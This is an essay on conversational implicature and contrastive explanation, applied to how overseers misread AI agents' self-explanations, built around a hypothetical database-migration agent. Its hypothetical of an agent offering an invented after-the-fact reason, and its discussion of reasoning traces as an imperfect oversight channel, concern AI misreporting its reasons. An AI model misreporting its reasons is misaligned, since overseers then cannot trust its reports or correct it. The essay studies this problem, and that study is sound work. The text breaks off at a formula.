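# Conversational Norms and the Misreading of AI Self-Explanations by Overseers

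## Conversational norms, why-questions and AI self-explanations

People can ask a language model why it did something, and it will answer in ordinary language. Such an answer is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it produced an output, refused a request or took an action. Its reader is often an overseer, a person or sometimes a second model that has to judge, approve or correct what the system does. Overseers tend to read these answers as they would read a colleague's, which usually convey more than they state. Philosophers and linguists have studied this implied meaning for half a century, mainly in talk between people. It matters for AI oversight because what an answer implies can be false even when everything it states is true.

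A constructed example shows how much an overseer can add to a short answer. A company has an AI agent that maintains its databases. One evening the agent's task is to run a migration, a scripted change to a database's structure that can destroy data if it goes wrong. In the morning the migration has not run. The operator asks why the agent did not run it, and the agent answers: "because the backup was more than a day old". The operator will probably come away with four beliefs that nobody stated:

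1. The answer explains why the agent held off rather than going ahead. It does not address why the agent held off rather than asking someone first.
2. A fresh backup would have been enough. With one, the agent would have run the migration.
3. Nothing else mattered.
4. The agent knows its own reasons.

Even if a fresh backup would have been enough for the agent to go ahead, something else could also have contributed to the delay. For example, a failed test that afternoon might have made the agent strict about backups.

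Overseers act on these beliefs. An operator who thinks a fresh backup would have been enough makes one and approves a second attempt. A developer who thinks nothing else mattered fixes the backup schedule and leaves the agent's other instructions alone. A security reviewer who thinks the agent knows its own reasons may take the episode as a sign of good judgment and trust its next refusal without checking.

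Inferring more from an explanation than it literally says is often useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people and model judges a model's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. This is the same kind of prediction as "with a fresh backup it would have run". Explanations improved both groups' predictions, although the models studied (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3) are now old.

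### Self-explanations, reasoning traces and summaries

The agent's reply to the operator came after the event. Hong and Roth collected explanations of this sort by asking a model to justify an answer it had already given, without changing it. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. The order makes a formal difference, which *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable models for mobile networks, sets out. Write $x$ for the input, $t$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer. Then

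$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t).$$

The model samples a trace $t$ given the input $x$, then samples an answer $y$ given both, so the trace can help cause the answer. A later self-explanation $e$ is sampled from $p(e \mid x, t, y)$, or from $p(e \mid x, y)$ if the system has discarded the trace. Because the self-explanation comes after the answer, it cannot have helped cause the answer, though it may correctly describe a cause.

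The formula allows for the trace to influence the answer, but how much it does so is an empirical question. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) calls chain-of-thought "an Imperfect Oversight Channel" in its subtitle. A trace is also not necessarily a better guide to what a model will do next than an explanation given afterwards. In Hong and Roth's experiment, traces raised the average accuracy of the weaker of two model judges by 0.302, and later explanations raised it by 0.315. For the stronger judge, the gains were 0.149 and 0.156.

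Often the overseer sees only a summary of the trace, not the trace itself or a reply to a question. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* describes "internal reasoning tokens" that its models use before they respond. In the company's forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a developer understood the documentation to mean that users get a summary instead of the raw text, then learned that the gpt-oss model gives full access. The API reference, as quoted in another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, recommends the summary for "debugging and understanding the model's reasoning process". Anyone who debugs from a summary has to guess whether a factor is missing because it played no part or because the summary left it out.

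Hong and Roth also apply the word "self-explanation" to traces. The narrower sense, a reply to someone who wants to know why, is better suited to studying conversational inference, because a trace isn't obviously addressed to anyone.

### How a listener works out an implicature

The standard theory of these inferences comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967 and published the central part in 1975 as *Logic and Conversation*. Grice observed that talk is normally a joint effort with some shared purpose. Speakers therefore expect one another to follow what he called the cooperative principle, which is to contribute what that purpose requires at each point in the conversation. He divided the maxims under this principle into four groups.

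- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** say only things that you think are true and have good grounds for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice thought the same expectations applied to practical work. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six.

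An implicature is something a speaker means without saying it. In Grice's best-known example, a driver standing beside a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open or has petrol to sell. But the reply would be useless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open, or at least that it may be.

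Grice insisted that a listener must be able to replace the hunch with an argument, and he gave a general pattern for it. Applied to the operator's belief that nothing else mattered, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent has said that it did not run the migration because the backup was more than a day old.
2. I asked for its reasons, and I have no sign that it is failing to cooperate.
3. If it had another reason, naming only the backup would give me less than I need.
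4. So it must think that the backup was the only reason. It can tell that I will work this out, and it has done nothing to stop me.
5. It therefore means that nothing else mattered.

Step 2 matters most, and it holds only under certain conditions, including that the speaker knows the relevant facts. People also do not apply it uniformly to software. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) cites earlier findings that readers interpret implicatures differently depending on whether they see an AI as autonomous or as a tool.

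The belief that the agent knows its own reasons rests on the maxim of Quality. *How inferences arise, and neurodiversity in inference making*, a chapter in an eCampusOntario linguistics textbook, describes someone who wonders how the game went and hears from a friend that the Blue Jays won. The listener assumes that the friend saw the result somewhere, though the friend hasn't said so. Listeners likewise assume that an agent has grounds for a reason it states flatly.

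A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not a logical consequence, without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paul Grice* shows this with the garage example, where the passer-by can add "but I don't know whether it is open" to remove the implicature without retracting the original remark. The agent could likewise have cancelled the implicature behind each of the operator's four beliefs.

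| What the operator infers | Main source | Words the agent could have added |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is with running the migration | Relation | "and I mean that this is why I skipped it instead of asking you" |
| A fresh backup would have been enough | Quantity | "though a fresh one would not have settled it" |
| Nothing else mattered | Quantity | "among other things" |
| The agent knows its own reasons | Quality | "as far as I can reconstruct it" |

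The agent could not add "though the backup was an hour old" or "though its age made no difference" without taking back what it had just said. The content of the answer includes the backup's age and the claim that this age was a reason, but none of the operator's four beliefs.

Listeners also differ in how readily they rely on implied meaning. The same textbook chapter describes a study by Wilson and Bishop in which 66 autistic and 118 non-autistic adults read short exchanges. In one, a character is asked whether she could hear the police and replies that there were lots of trains going past. Non-autistic adults typically concluded that she could not. Autistic adults were about six times as likely to choose "don't know". When the researchers removed that option, those who had chosen it had about a 91% probability of answering "no", so most of them had evidently seen the implied meaning but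 declined to rely on it. Several complained that they did not have enough information. An overseer would be right to be equally cautious about what the migration answer implies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several challenges to Grice's theory. One is that he left the maxims too vague to explain many cases. Wilson and Sperber propose deriving the maxims from more general principles, and LePore and Stone argue that linguistic rules govern most of what Grice attributed to pragmatics. These disputes change little for the operator, because on any of these accounts a sentence regularly leads people to believe things that its literal content does not guarantee.

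### Explanation as conversation

Around 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton applied Grice's general theory of conversation to causal explanation. Earlier psychologists had largely treated explaining as finding causes, the way a scientist would. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) argued that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", and that a good answer must satisfy Grice's maxims as well as name a cause.

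Philosophers who study why-questions distinguish the fact, the foil and the contrast class. The fact is what happened, in this case that the migration did not run. The foil is the unrealized alternative the questioner has in mind, such as the migration running on schedule. The contrast class is the full set of alternatives against which someone asks the question. Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil, but the operator's plainly has one, and the agent has to guess it.

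Hilton split explaining into two stages. The explainer first looks for the account that is most probably true, then adapts it to what the listener wants to know and already knows. His main example was the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket and hot gas burned through. The explainer should mention the seals to someone asking about the shuttle's design, and the weather to someone asking about the decision to launch. Both answers come from the same chain of events and are equally likely to be true. Hilton added that if we cite the cold to explain why this launch failed when others had not, the seals remain a necessary part of what happened, and engineers may still want to redesign them. A listener who heard only about the weather, and assumed that nothing else mattered, would see no reason to change the seals.

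Hilton also had experimental evidence that people judge an explanation's truth separately from its relevance. In one case, a watch breaks when a hammer hits it. When participants learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they rated the hammer explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, but no less true. In another case, a factory worker with lung cancer blames his workplace. When participants learned that he smokes heavily and that the disease runs in his family, they rated the workplace explanation as less true as well. A speaker can therefore omit a cause because it seems too obvious to mention, and the omission is then poor evidence that the cause had no effect.

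This work reached AI research largely through *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), which surveyed more than 250 social science publications. Miller complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuition of what makes a good explanation. He reported four findings: people want to know why one thing happened rather than another; they select one or two causes from very many, and their selection is biased; they find causes more satisfying than probabilities; and they fit explanations to what they think the listener believes. In a short passage on implicature, he warned designers to consider what people might infer from a literal explanation, "both correctly and incorrectly". Miller was writing mainly about planners and classifiers, whose explanations a designer could shape in advance. A language model composes its reply on the spot, and usually nobody checks what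 the reply implies before the operator reads it.

### False explanations and false inferences

An overseer can form a false belief about a model's reasons in two ways, and the migration example can show the difference. Suppose the agent's configuration contained a freeze, an instruction barring changes to that server during the week.

In one version of the story, the agent never looked at the backup. The freeze stopped it, and it produced the line about the backup only when the operator asked. The explanation is then false, even if the backup was more than a day old, because the backup's age had no influence on what the agent did. Researchers treat this as a problem of faithfulness, which *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) defines as whether an explanation accurately reflects the causal factors that produced an output. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought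 Generation* (2026) raises a related worry about explanations that "merely justify precommitted answers". Miller likewise separates justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good, from an explanation of how the system reached it. An old backup is a strong justification for not running a migration, which is partly why the false explanation is so easy to believe.

In the other version, the agent did check the backup, and either the backup's age or the freeze alone would have stopped the migration. The agent's explanation is therefore true, but the operator wrongly concludes that a fresh backup would have been enough for the migration to go ahead. Grice allowed that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. He also noted that someone who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead.

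The operator can tell the two stories apart by lifting the freeze and leaving the old backup alone, in a copy of the system where nothing is at stake. If the agent now runs the migration, its explanation was false. If it still refuses, the backup's age did count, and the operator's mistake was to infer that nothing else did. Making a fresh backup, the operator's natural next move, would not settle the question, because the agent refuses again in both stories while the freeze is in place. The two problems also need different remedies. Training a model never to invent reasons would not help an operator who takes one true reason to be the only one.

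The boundary is less clear than the example suggests, because on a strict reading of faithfulness, an explanation that names one of two causal factors is already partly unfaithful. The older terms "soundness" and "completeness" avoid this problem. Soundness is whether an explanation is correct, and completeness is whether it identifies all the underlying causes. In a study that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues varied the two separately in explanations of song recommendations. Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when they got them, so they apparently noticed that something was missing. The operator has less reason to suspect an omission, since "because the backup was more than a day old" sounds like a complete answer.

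## The unstated contrast in a why-question

The operator in the migration example asked why the agent had not run the migration, but did not include a "rather than" clause. The agent had to supply the foil itself, and a different foil would have made a different answer correct.

The usual illustration is a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robs banks, Sutton replies, "because that's where the money is". *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) points out that the questioner wondered why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing them, while Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. His reply is true, but it doesn't tell the questioner anything useful.

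The same sentence is a sensible answer when the foil is stealing jewels. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2013), in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, found the line credited to Sutton in a January 1951 magazine article. In the earliest interview O'Toole found in which Sutton uses it, from March 1952, Sutton explains that the jewels he had been stealing from society women were getting hard to sell, so he returned to banks because "that's where the money is". In a 1976 memoir, Sutton denied ever making the famous remark and said he robbed banks "Because I enjoyed it", which does answer why he robbed them at all.

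### Van Fraassen's three parts of a why-question

The philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel independently built a theory on this kind of case in the early 1980s, according to the Evolving Thoughts blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*. Until then, most philosophers had thought that explaining an event meant deriving it from laws of nature and starting conditions. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes critics' objection that these older accounts neglect what prompted someone to ask and what would satisfy that person.

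In van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), a why-question has three parts: a topic $P$ (the fact to explain), a contrast class $X$, and a relevance relation $R$, which determines what sort of factor counts as an answer. Two people can ask different questions in the same words, because the words usually give only the topic.

Van Fraassen illustrates the contrast class with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the questioner wants to know why Adam ate it rather than handing it back to Eve, "because he was hungry" is a good answer. If the question is why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, hunger doesn't explain the choice, since any fruit would have satisfied it. A speaker can show which one they mean by stressing "ate" or "apple", but a typed question usually has no stress.

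Sometimes a change of contrast class leaves a question with no answer. Paresis is a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and few of them do. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has it. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. Now suppose the members of his country club ask why he, of all the members, has it, just after discovering that they have all had untreated syphilis. The fact to explain is the same, but syphilis no longer distinguishes him from the others, and there is nothing else to cite.

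The relevance relation can vary while the contrast stays the same. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. Most fathers would find this cheeky, because they wanted an answer like "we are expecting company". But if the two of them are rewiring the house, and the father fears that he has created a short circuit around the switch, the son has told him what he needs to know. In both cases the question is why the light is on rather than off.

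Van Fraassen also thought that answers to different questions cannot simply be combined. He borrowed a case from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a doctor blames a road death on haemorrhage, a barrister on the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder on the brakes and a civic planner on tall shrubs at the turning. The planner takes the brakes as given and says the accident could still have been avoided, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and says the same. In the migration case, the database team might take the agent's instructions as given and blame the backup schedule, while the agent's developers take the schedule as given and blame the instructions. A complete log of the evening would not settle which of them to listen to. Van Fraassen argued that even an omniscient being would have only information, and no explanations, unless it had particular interests that raised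 particular questions.

A good answer, on this account, favours $P$ over the other members of $X$. It is hard to define "favours". Van Fraassen discusses a proposal by Bengt Hansson, on which $A$ is a good answer exactly when $A$ makes $P$ more probable than the average member of the contrast class:

$$\Pr(P \mid A) > \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{Q \in X} \Pr(Q \mid A).$$

This test accepts too many explanations. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so "because she took vitamin C" passes as an explanation of why she recovered rather than staying ill. It would pass even if vitamin C had no effect on colds.

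### Lipton's difference condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton used causes instead of probabilities. In *Making a Difference*, he argues that to explain why $P$ happened rather than $Q$, we should cite a cause of $P$ that has no counterpart in the history of not-$Q$. For example, suppose syphilis caused Smith to get paresis ($P$), while Jones did not get paresis (not-$Q$). If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis but doesn't explain the difference between them.

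The condition also explains how people can disagree about a cause and all be right. During a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing food. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in years without a drought. The lack of stored food explains why the famine is in India rather than in other countries that had a drought but had stored food.

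Lipton modelled this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for the cause among the differences. Choosing a foil sets up this comparison and holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities nobody has noticed. Lipton thought this was a large part of the reason for asking contrastive questions. The question "How would things have been different if there had been no famine?" is too vague to answer, and a foil makes it manageable.

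The contrast is also useful for repairs. If a car is belching black smoke, a full list of causes may not help the owner, because many of them also make the car run, and removing one could stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. An operator with a misbehaving agent is in a similar position, since most causes of a bad action, such as the agent's access to the database, also contribute to its useful work.

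Lipton left several problems open. One is what makes an event in one history the counterpart of an event in the other. Another is what an explanation must mention when fact and foil differ in several causes, as they usually do, whether those differences favor the same outcome or opposing ones.

### Objections to contrastive explanation

The philosopher David Lewis accepted contrastive questions but gave them a smaller role. In *Causal Explanation*, he argues that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which is always enormous. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner may all help cause a car crash, and people who each name a different one as "the cause" disagree only about which part matters for their purposes. Adding "rather than" to a question is one way to specify which part we want, namely the causes that would have been absent from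 the history of the alternative. Lewis once visited Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than the others, because it would equally have helped cause a visit to any of them.

Lipton objected that Lewis's test is too permissive. Suppose that both Monash and Oxford had invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would pass the test, because it would still be a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it wouldn't explain why he chose Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton's own condition rules it out, because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

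Lewis held that we can explain a chance event by describing its causal history, but can never explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, because the two histories would have been the same up to that point. This matters for language models because they usually sample their output. Suppose an operator runs the same agent twice with the same instructions and the same old backup, and one run skips the migration while the other goes ahead. If the operator asks the first agent why it held off when the other did not, the only difference between the runs is the random draw. "Because the backup was more than a day old" may correctly describe part of the first run's history, but it cannot answer that question.

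Dennis Temple and David-Hillel Ruben wanted to reduce contrastive questions to ordinary ones, and John Carroll later defended the same idea. Temple's version replaces "rather than" with "and not", so that the questioner wants to know only why $P$ happened and $Q$ did not. This has some appeal because the two phrasings seem to mean the same, as *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* points out. It would also let an explainer account for what happened without considering foils.

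Lipton replied with an example. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he went to see *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out. If the reduction were right, anything that explained why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* would also explain why he saw *Jumpers*. Carroll accepted this and said that the preference explains both. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) answers with the example of someone who hates contemporary plays and hates older ones even more. That person also prefers contemporary plays, but it would be bizarre to give this preference as the reason they went to the theatre.

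Gijsbers explains the difference by what the foil allows the answerer to assume. Someone asked "Why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" can take for granted that it was going to be one or the other. A defender of the reduction could add this assumption to the theory, but then the contrastive question would no longer be a pair of ordinary ones. Gijsbers concedes that "Why did Smith, rather than Jones, get paresis?" really is two questions, one about each man, and Carroll relied on cases like it. But the contrastivists seem to me to have the better argument about choices between incompatible options, such as the agent's choice between running the migration and skipping it. An agent that takes the question to be "Why skip it rather than run it?" may take for granted that it was going to do one or the other. It then has no reason to mention that it could have asked someone.

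Gijsbers argues that an answer can also imply a contrast, which can mislead. If the agent had said, "because it was a production database with an old backup", an operator would probably take "production" to mean "rather than a test database", and infer that the agent would have gone ahead on a test database. But if the agent applies the same rule to both, the contrast is irrelevant, even though the answer is true. Gijsbers argues that superfluous detail harms an explanation only when it suggests an irrelevant contrast.

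### How people work out the foil

The philosophers mostly assumed that context makes the foil clear. Besch and Gerstenberg tested how readers work out which foil is meant. They wrote 15 vignettes, three variations on each of five short scenarios, and recruited 200 people in the United States to read them. In one scenario Sally opens a window, and someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" The possible foils were that Frank opened it, that Sally left it shut, and that Sally turned on the air conditioning. The variations changed who wanted cooler air, whether it was hotter inside or outside, and whether the window or the air conditioning would work better.

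Each participant saw all 15 vignettes but answered only one kind of question about them. About 50 people chose what the questioner had meant, for example "Why did Sally instead of Frank open the window?" Three other groups of about 50 each chose among the corresponding events. One group read the background but not the outcome and said what could happen next (prior expectation). Another learned what Sally had done and picked the alternative closest to it (closeness). The last also learned what she had done, but said what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation).

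The researchers then compared how often each of the 45 options was chosen in the different groups.

| Judgment | Correlation with choice of foil | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could have happened instead | .82 | .67 |
| What is closest to what happened | .62 | .37 |
| What could happen next | .58 | .33 |

A second analysis tested whether each judgment predicted individual choices better than assuming that all three foils were equally likely. Hindsight expectation did much better than this baseline, closeness did better by a smaller margin, and prior expectation did worse.

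The gap between hindsight and prior expectation is interesting because the two were closely correlated (.86). Besch and Gerstenberg think that readers learn something from the event itself. In one variation, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anyone acts, Frank seems likely to do something. Once we know that Sally opened the window, we may suppose that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour, and the puzzle becomes why she didn't use the air conditioning.

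No real questioner took part, so the experiment shows which foil readers tend to settle on, but not whether they were right. The instructions also told participants to assume that the questioner knew the same things about the scenario as they did, whereas operators and agents often know different things. An agent may have seen a failed test that the operator never heard about, and the operator may have spent the evening waiting for a message that the agent didn't know was expected. I expect people to guess worse in those conditions, although this experiment did not test that.

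Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same 15 vignettes to four language models, 50 times for each vignette and question type. The table shows the number of vignettes where a model's most frequent foil was also the one most people chose.

| Model | Matches with people's top choice |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 |

Guessing among three options would produce about five matches in 15 vignettes, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. With so few vignettes, the difference between 12 and 10 matches does not mean much. Even the two better models spread their choices differently from people. The models' foils also did not follow reliably from their own judgments of what could have happened instead. Those judgments explained 37% of the variance in GPT-5.2's foils, compared with 67% for people.

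Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models' choices overlap with human patterns but don't come from the same kind of reasoning. I don't think the experiment can establish that. The models had to reply with a single letter, which left them no room to reason first, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with reasoning written out. The three foils were also fixed in advance, whereas an agent in use has to think of the foil as well as choose it. All four models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current one would guess wrong. It is still a reason not to assume that models and people infer the same foil. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had checked this.

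They also raise a possibility that would matter for self-explanations even if models became much better at this task. Explainers may favour foils for which they have a coherent answer. An agent with a neat reason for not running a migration, but none for failing to ask about it, would then tend to interpret a why-question as being about not running it.

### When operator, agent and reader have different foils

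A fuller version of the migration story shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent had to migrate four databases that evening, and a failed test in the afternoon had made it strict about backups. It migrated three of the databases because their backups were fresh, and skipped the fourth because its backup was more than a day old. The agent's configuration did not let it message anyone after six o'clock. It could have made a fresh backup of the fourth database, but its plan for the evening didn't include that step.

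"Why did you not run it?" now has at least four correct answers.

| Unstated end of the question | Correct answer | Does the backup's age answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| "... rather than running it on schedule?" | The backup was old, and the failed test had made the agent strict | Partly |
| "... when you ran the other three?" | The other three had fresh backups | Yes |
| "... rather than asking me?" | The agent could not send messages after six | No |
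| "... rather than making a fresh backup first?" | The agent's plan did not include it | No |

Suppose the operator was at a desk all evening and would have replied within a minute, and now wants to know why the agent didn't ask. The agent assumes the foil is running the migration, so it gives its usual answer, "because the backup was more than a day old". The operator thinks this explains why it didn't ask, concludes that the agent considers old backups too minor to raise, and adds an instruction to ask about them. The next evening the agent skips another migration without asking, because it still can't send messages after six. Lewis's test would have exposed the mismatch, since the backup would have been just as old if the agent had sent a message, so its age can't explain why the agent didn't send one.

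A mismatch is harder to spot when the answer nearly fits. This time the operator means "rather than running it on schedule", but the agent compares the skipped migration with the three it ran. By Lipton's condition, the agent is right to cite the old backup, because it has no counterpart in the other three cases. The agent leaves out the failed test because that made it strict about all four migrations. The operator, who was not thinking about the other three, concludes that the agent never runs a migration on a day-old backup, and stops checking backups. A week later there is no failed test, so the agent is less strict and runs a migration without a recent backup.

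The operator and the agent can also understand each other perfectly and still mislead someone else. Suppose both take the question to be why the agent did not run on schedule, and a security reviewer reads their exchange afterwards. The reviewer thinks the agent should obviously have replaced the old backup, and so reads the answer as an explanation of why it did not make a new one. But an old backup is a reason to make a new one, so the answer is puzzling. Assuming that it must be relevant, the reviewer may decide that the agent had no access to the backup system and recommend giving it wider permissions. The agent already had all the access it needed, so the wider permissions only add risk.

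All three foils can occur in one exchange. The operator asks about the missing message, the agent explains why it did not go ahead, and the reviewer wonders about a fresh backup. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil. "Why did you skip it rather than ask me?" would have prevented the operator's first mistake. It would help the reviewer less if the incident report quoted the agent's answer without the question.

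## What listeners infer from the cause an explanation names

Even when the operator and the agent have the same foil in mind, several causes would usually answer the question. In the migration example, the old backup, the failed test and the agent's instructions to check backups all contributed, but the agent mentioned only the old backup. Naming one or a few of an event's many causes is called causal selection. People select causes in fairly regular ways, so a listener can infer what situation would have led a sensible speaker to pick this one.

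Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of a flatmate, Suzy, who must pass both an anatomy test and a physiology test to get into medical school. You remember that she knows one subject well and the other badly, but not which is which. Then you hear her cheer, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" You would naturally guess that anatomy was her weak subject. She didn't say so, but she would probably have mentioned physiology if that had been the test she was likely to fail.

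### Normal and abnormal causes

An event can be abnormal because it rarely happens or because it breaks a rule. Earlier experiments had found that people tend to name the abnormal cause when an outcome needs both causes, and the normal one when either alone would have been enough. The second finding surprised researchers, who had assumed for decades that people always prefer abnormal causes.

Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested whether listeners can use the pattern in reverse. Some participants watched animations in which two balls, A and B, each had to get past a blocker to hit a third ball, E, and send it through a gate. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. For some participants, E needed both hits to go through the gate, and for others one was enough. A second group saw an office with a motion detector, where the boss had told one of two employees to come in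 at nine and the other to stay away. Both came in anyway and set off the detector.

In each case both causes occurred, and participants chose which better explained the outcome. They then learned that a fictional participant, Ben, had seen a similar scene and named, for example, ball A as the better explanation. The picture no longer showed which ball had faced the difficult blocker, or who the boss had told to stay away. Participants used a slider to show which version they thought Ben had seen.

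The first experiment included 154 of its 210 recruits after excluding people who had misunderstood the set-up. Of these, 89% named the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary, and 32% did so when either was sufficient. Their interpretations of Ben's explanation followed the same pattern.

| Type of abnormality | Causal structure | Named the abnormal cause | Inferred that Ben's cause was abnormal |
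|---|---|---|---|
| Rare event | Both necessary | 93% | 90% |
| Rare event | Either sufficient | 27% | 43% |
| Broken rule | Both necessary | 87% | 91% |
| Broken rule | Either sufficient | 37% | 41% |

On a scale from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal), the average judgment was 84.6 when both causes were necessary and 41.4 when either was sufficient. The second figure is a little below the midpoint, so listeners learned much less about normality in that case. Participants also tended to assume Ben would have said what they would have said.

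The second experiment, with 143 participants after exclusions, reversed the problem. Participants knew which cause was abnormal, but the picture no longer showed whether the outcome had needed both causes. They had to work out from Ben's choice which structure he had seen. On a scale where 100 meant that both causes were certainly necessary, they averaged 74.1 when Ben named the abnormal cause and 27.3 when he named the normal one. Someone who knew that anatomy was Suzy's weak subject could guess from her remark that the school required both tests.

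### How much a named cause should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule says how far such an inference should go. Suppose that a listener initially thinks it equally likely that both causes were necessary and that either was sufficient. The speaker then names the abnormal cause. With the selection rates from the first experiment,

$$P(\text{both necessary} \mid \text{abnormal cause named}) = \frac{0.89 \times 0.5}{0.89 \times 0.5 + 0.32 \times 0.5} \approx 0.74.$$

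This calculation is illustrative and doesn't describe how people actually reason. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg did the same calculation with the rates from their second experiment (87% and 33%) and got 0.725, close to the average judgment of 74.1. They also reported 0.275 as the probability that both causes were necessary after the speaker names the normal one. That seems to be a slip, because Bayes' rule gives $0.13/(0.13+0.67)$, or about 0.16. Participants' judgments, at 27.3, were more cautious than Bayes' rule implies.

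The inference depends on the speaker's habits. If a speaker picks causes regardless of normality, the two rates in the formula are equal and the probability stays at 0.5. It also stays at 0.5 if the speaker always names the abnormal cause, as 44 of the 143 participants in the second experiment did. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg point out that people could communicate equally well if everyone's preferences were reversed, because speaker and listener would still share them.

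Suppose the operator in the migration example knows the server was under a freeze that week, but not whether the agent skips every migration during a freeze or only those with an old backup. Freezes are common at this company and old backups are rare, so when the agent says "because the backup was more than a day old", it names the abnormal cause. An operator who reads this as a colleague's remark raises the probability that the freeze and the old backup were both necessary from 0.5 to about 0.74. If both were necessary, the migration would run with a fresh backup despite the freeze. But if the agent mentioned the backup only because it checked the backup last, the operator should have stayed at 0.5.

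The inference about normality can also mislead. Suppose the operator knows that the old backup and the failed test were both necessary, but not how often either happens. Hearing only about the backup, the operator assumes that old backups are unusual and leaves the backup schedule alone. If backups are late most evenings and failed tests are rare, the next failed test will stop another migration.

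Logs may not protect against such mistakes. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues (2023) asked 156 people to work out which parts of a three-part device activated which others. Some saw the parts light up, some read explanations such as "B activated because A activated", and some got both. Participants correctly identified about 44% of the connections after ten observations, 71% after ten explanations and 67% after ten of each, where guessing would give 33%. An ideal reasoner would have done better with both than with explanations alone, but people did not. For 48 of the 53 participants who had both, a model that ignored the observations fitted their answers better than one that used them.

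Participants had been told that the explanations were always true, so relying on them was fairly sensible. Operators have no such guarantee, but if they weigh evidence the same way, attaching a log to an agent's explanation may do little to correct what they infer from the explanation.

### Speakers choose causes that are useful to the listener

The pattern may arise because speakers name the cause most worth changing. In the experiment with the balls, suppose someone could decide whether a particular ball got past its blocker. The table shows how much this choice would change the probability that E goes through the gate.

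| Causal structure | Controlling the unlikely ball (20%) | Controlling the likely ball (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Either sufficient | 0.2 | 0.8 |

When both balls are necessary, the unlikely one is usually the one missing, so controlling it matters more. When either is sufficient, the likely ball usually produces the outcome. The larger number in each row is for the cause people tend to name.

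*Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 590 people in a game with two switches. One switch came on 80% of the time and the other 20%. After a round in which both came on, a teammate who did not know these odds asked why the team had scored (or lost) a point. The teammate was about to adjust one switch for the next round. Participants could name either switch or say both explanations were equally good.

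The researchers varied the causal structure, the team's goal (to win points or avoid losing them), and the effect of an adjustment. This changed which switch was best to adjust. For example, when either switch was enough to win a point, it was better to adjust the likely switch if the adjustment added 20 percentage points to its chance of coming on, but the unlikely switch if the adjustment set that chance to 90%.

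They modelled the speaker's choice of an utterance $m$ in a situation $w$ as

$$P(m \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\lambda\, U_{\text{rel}}(m, w) + (1-\lambda)\, U_{\text{acc}}(m, w)]\big).$$

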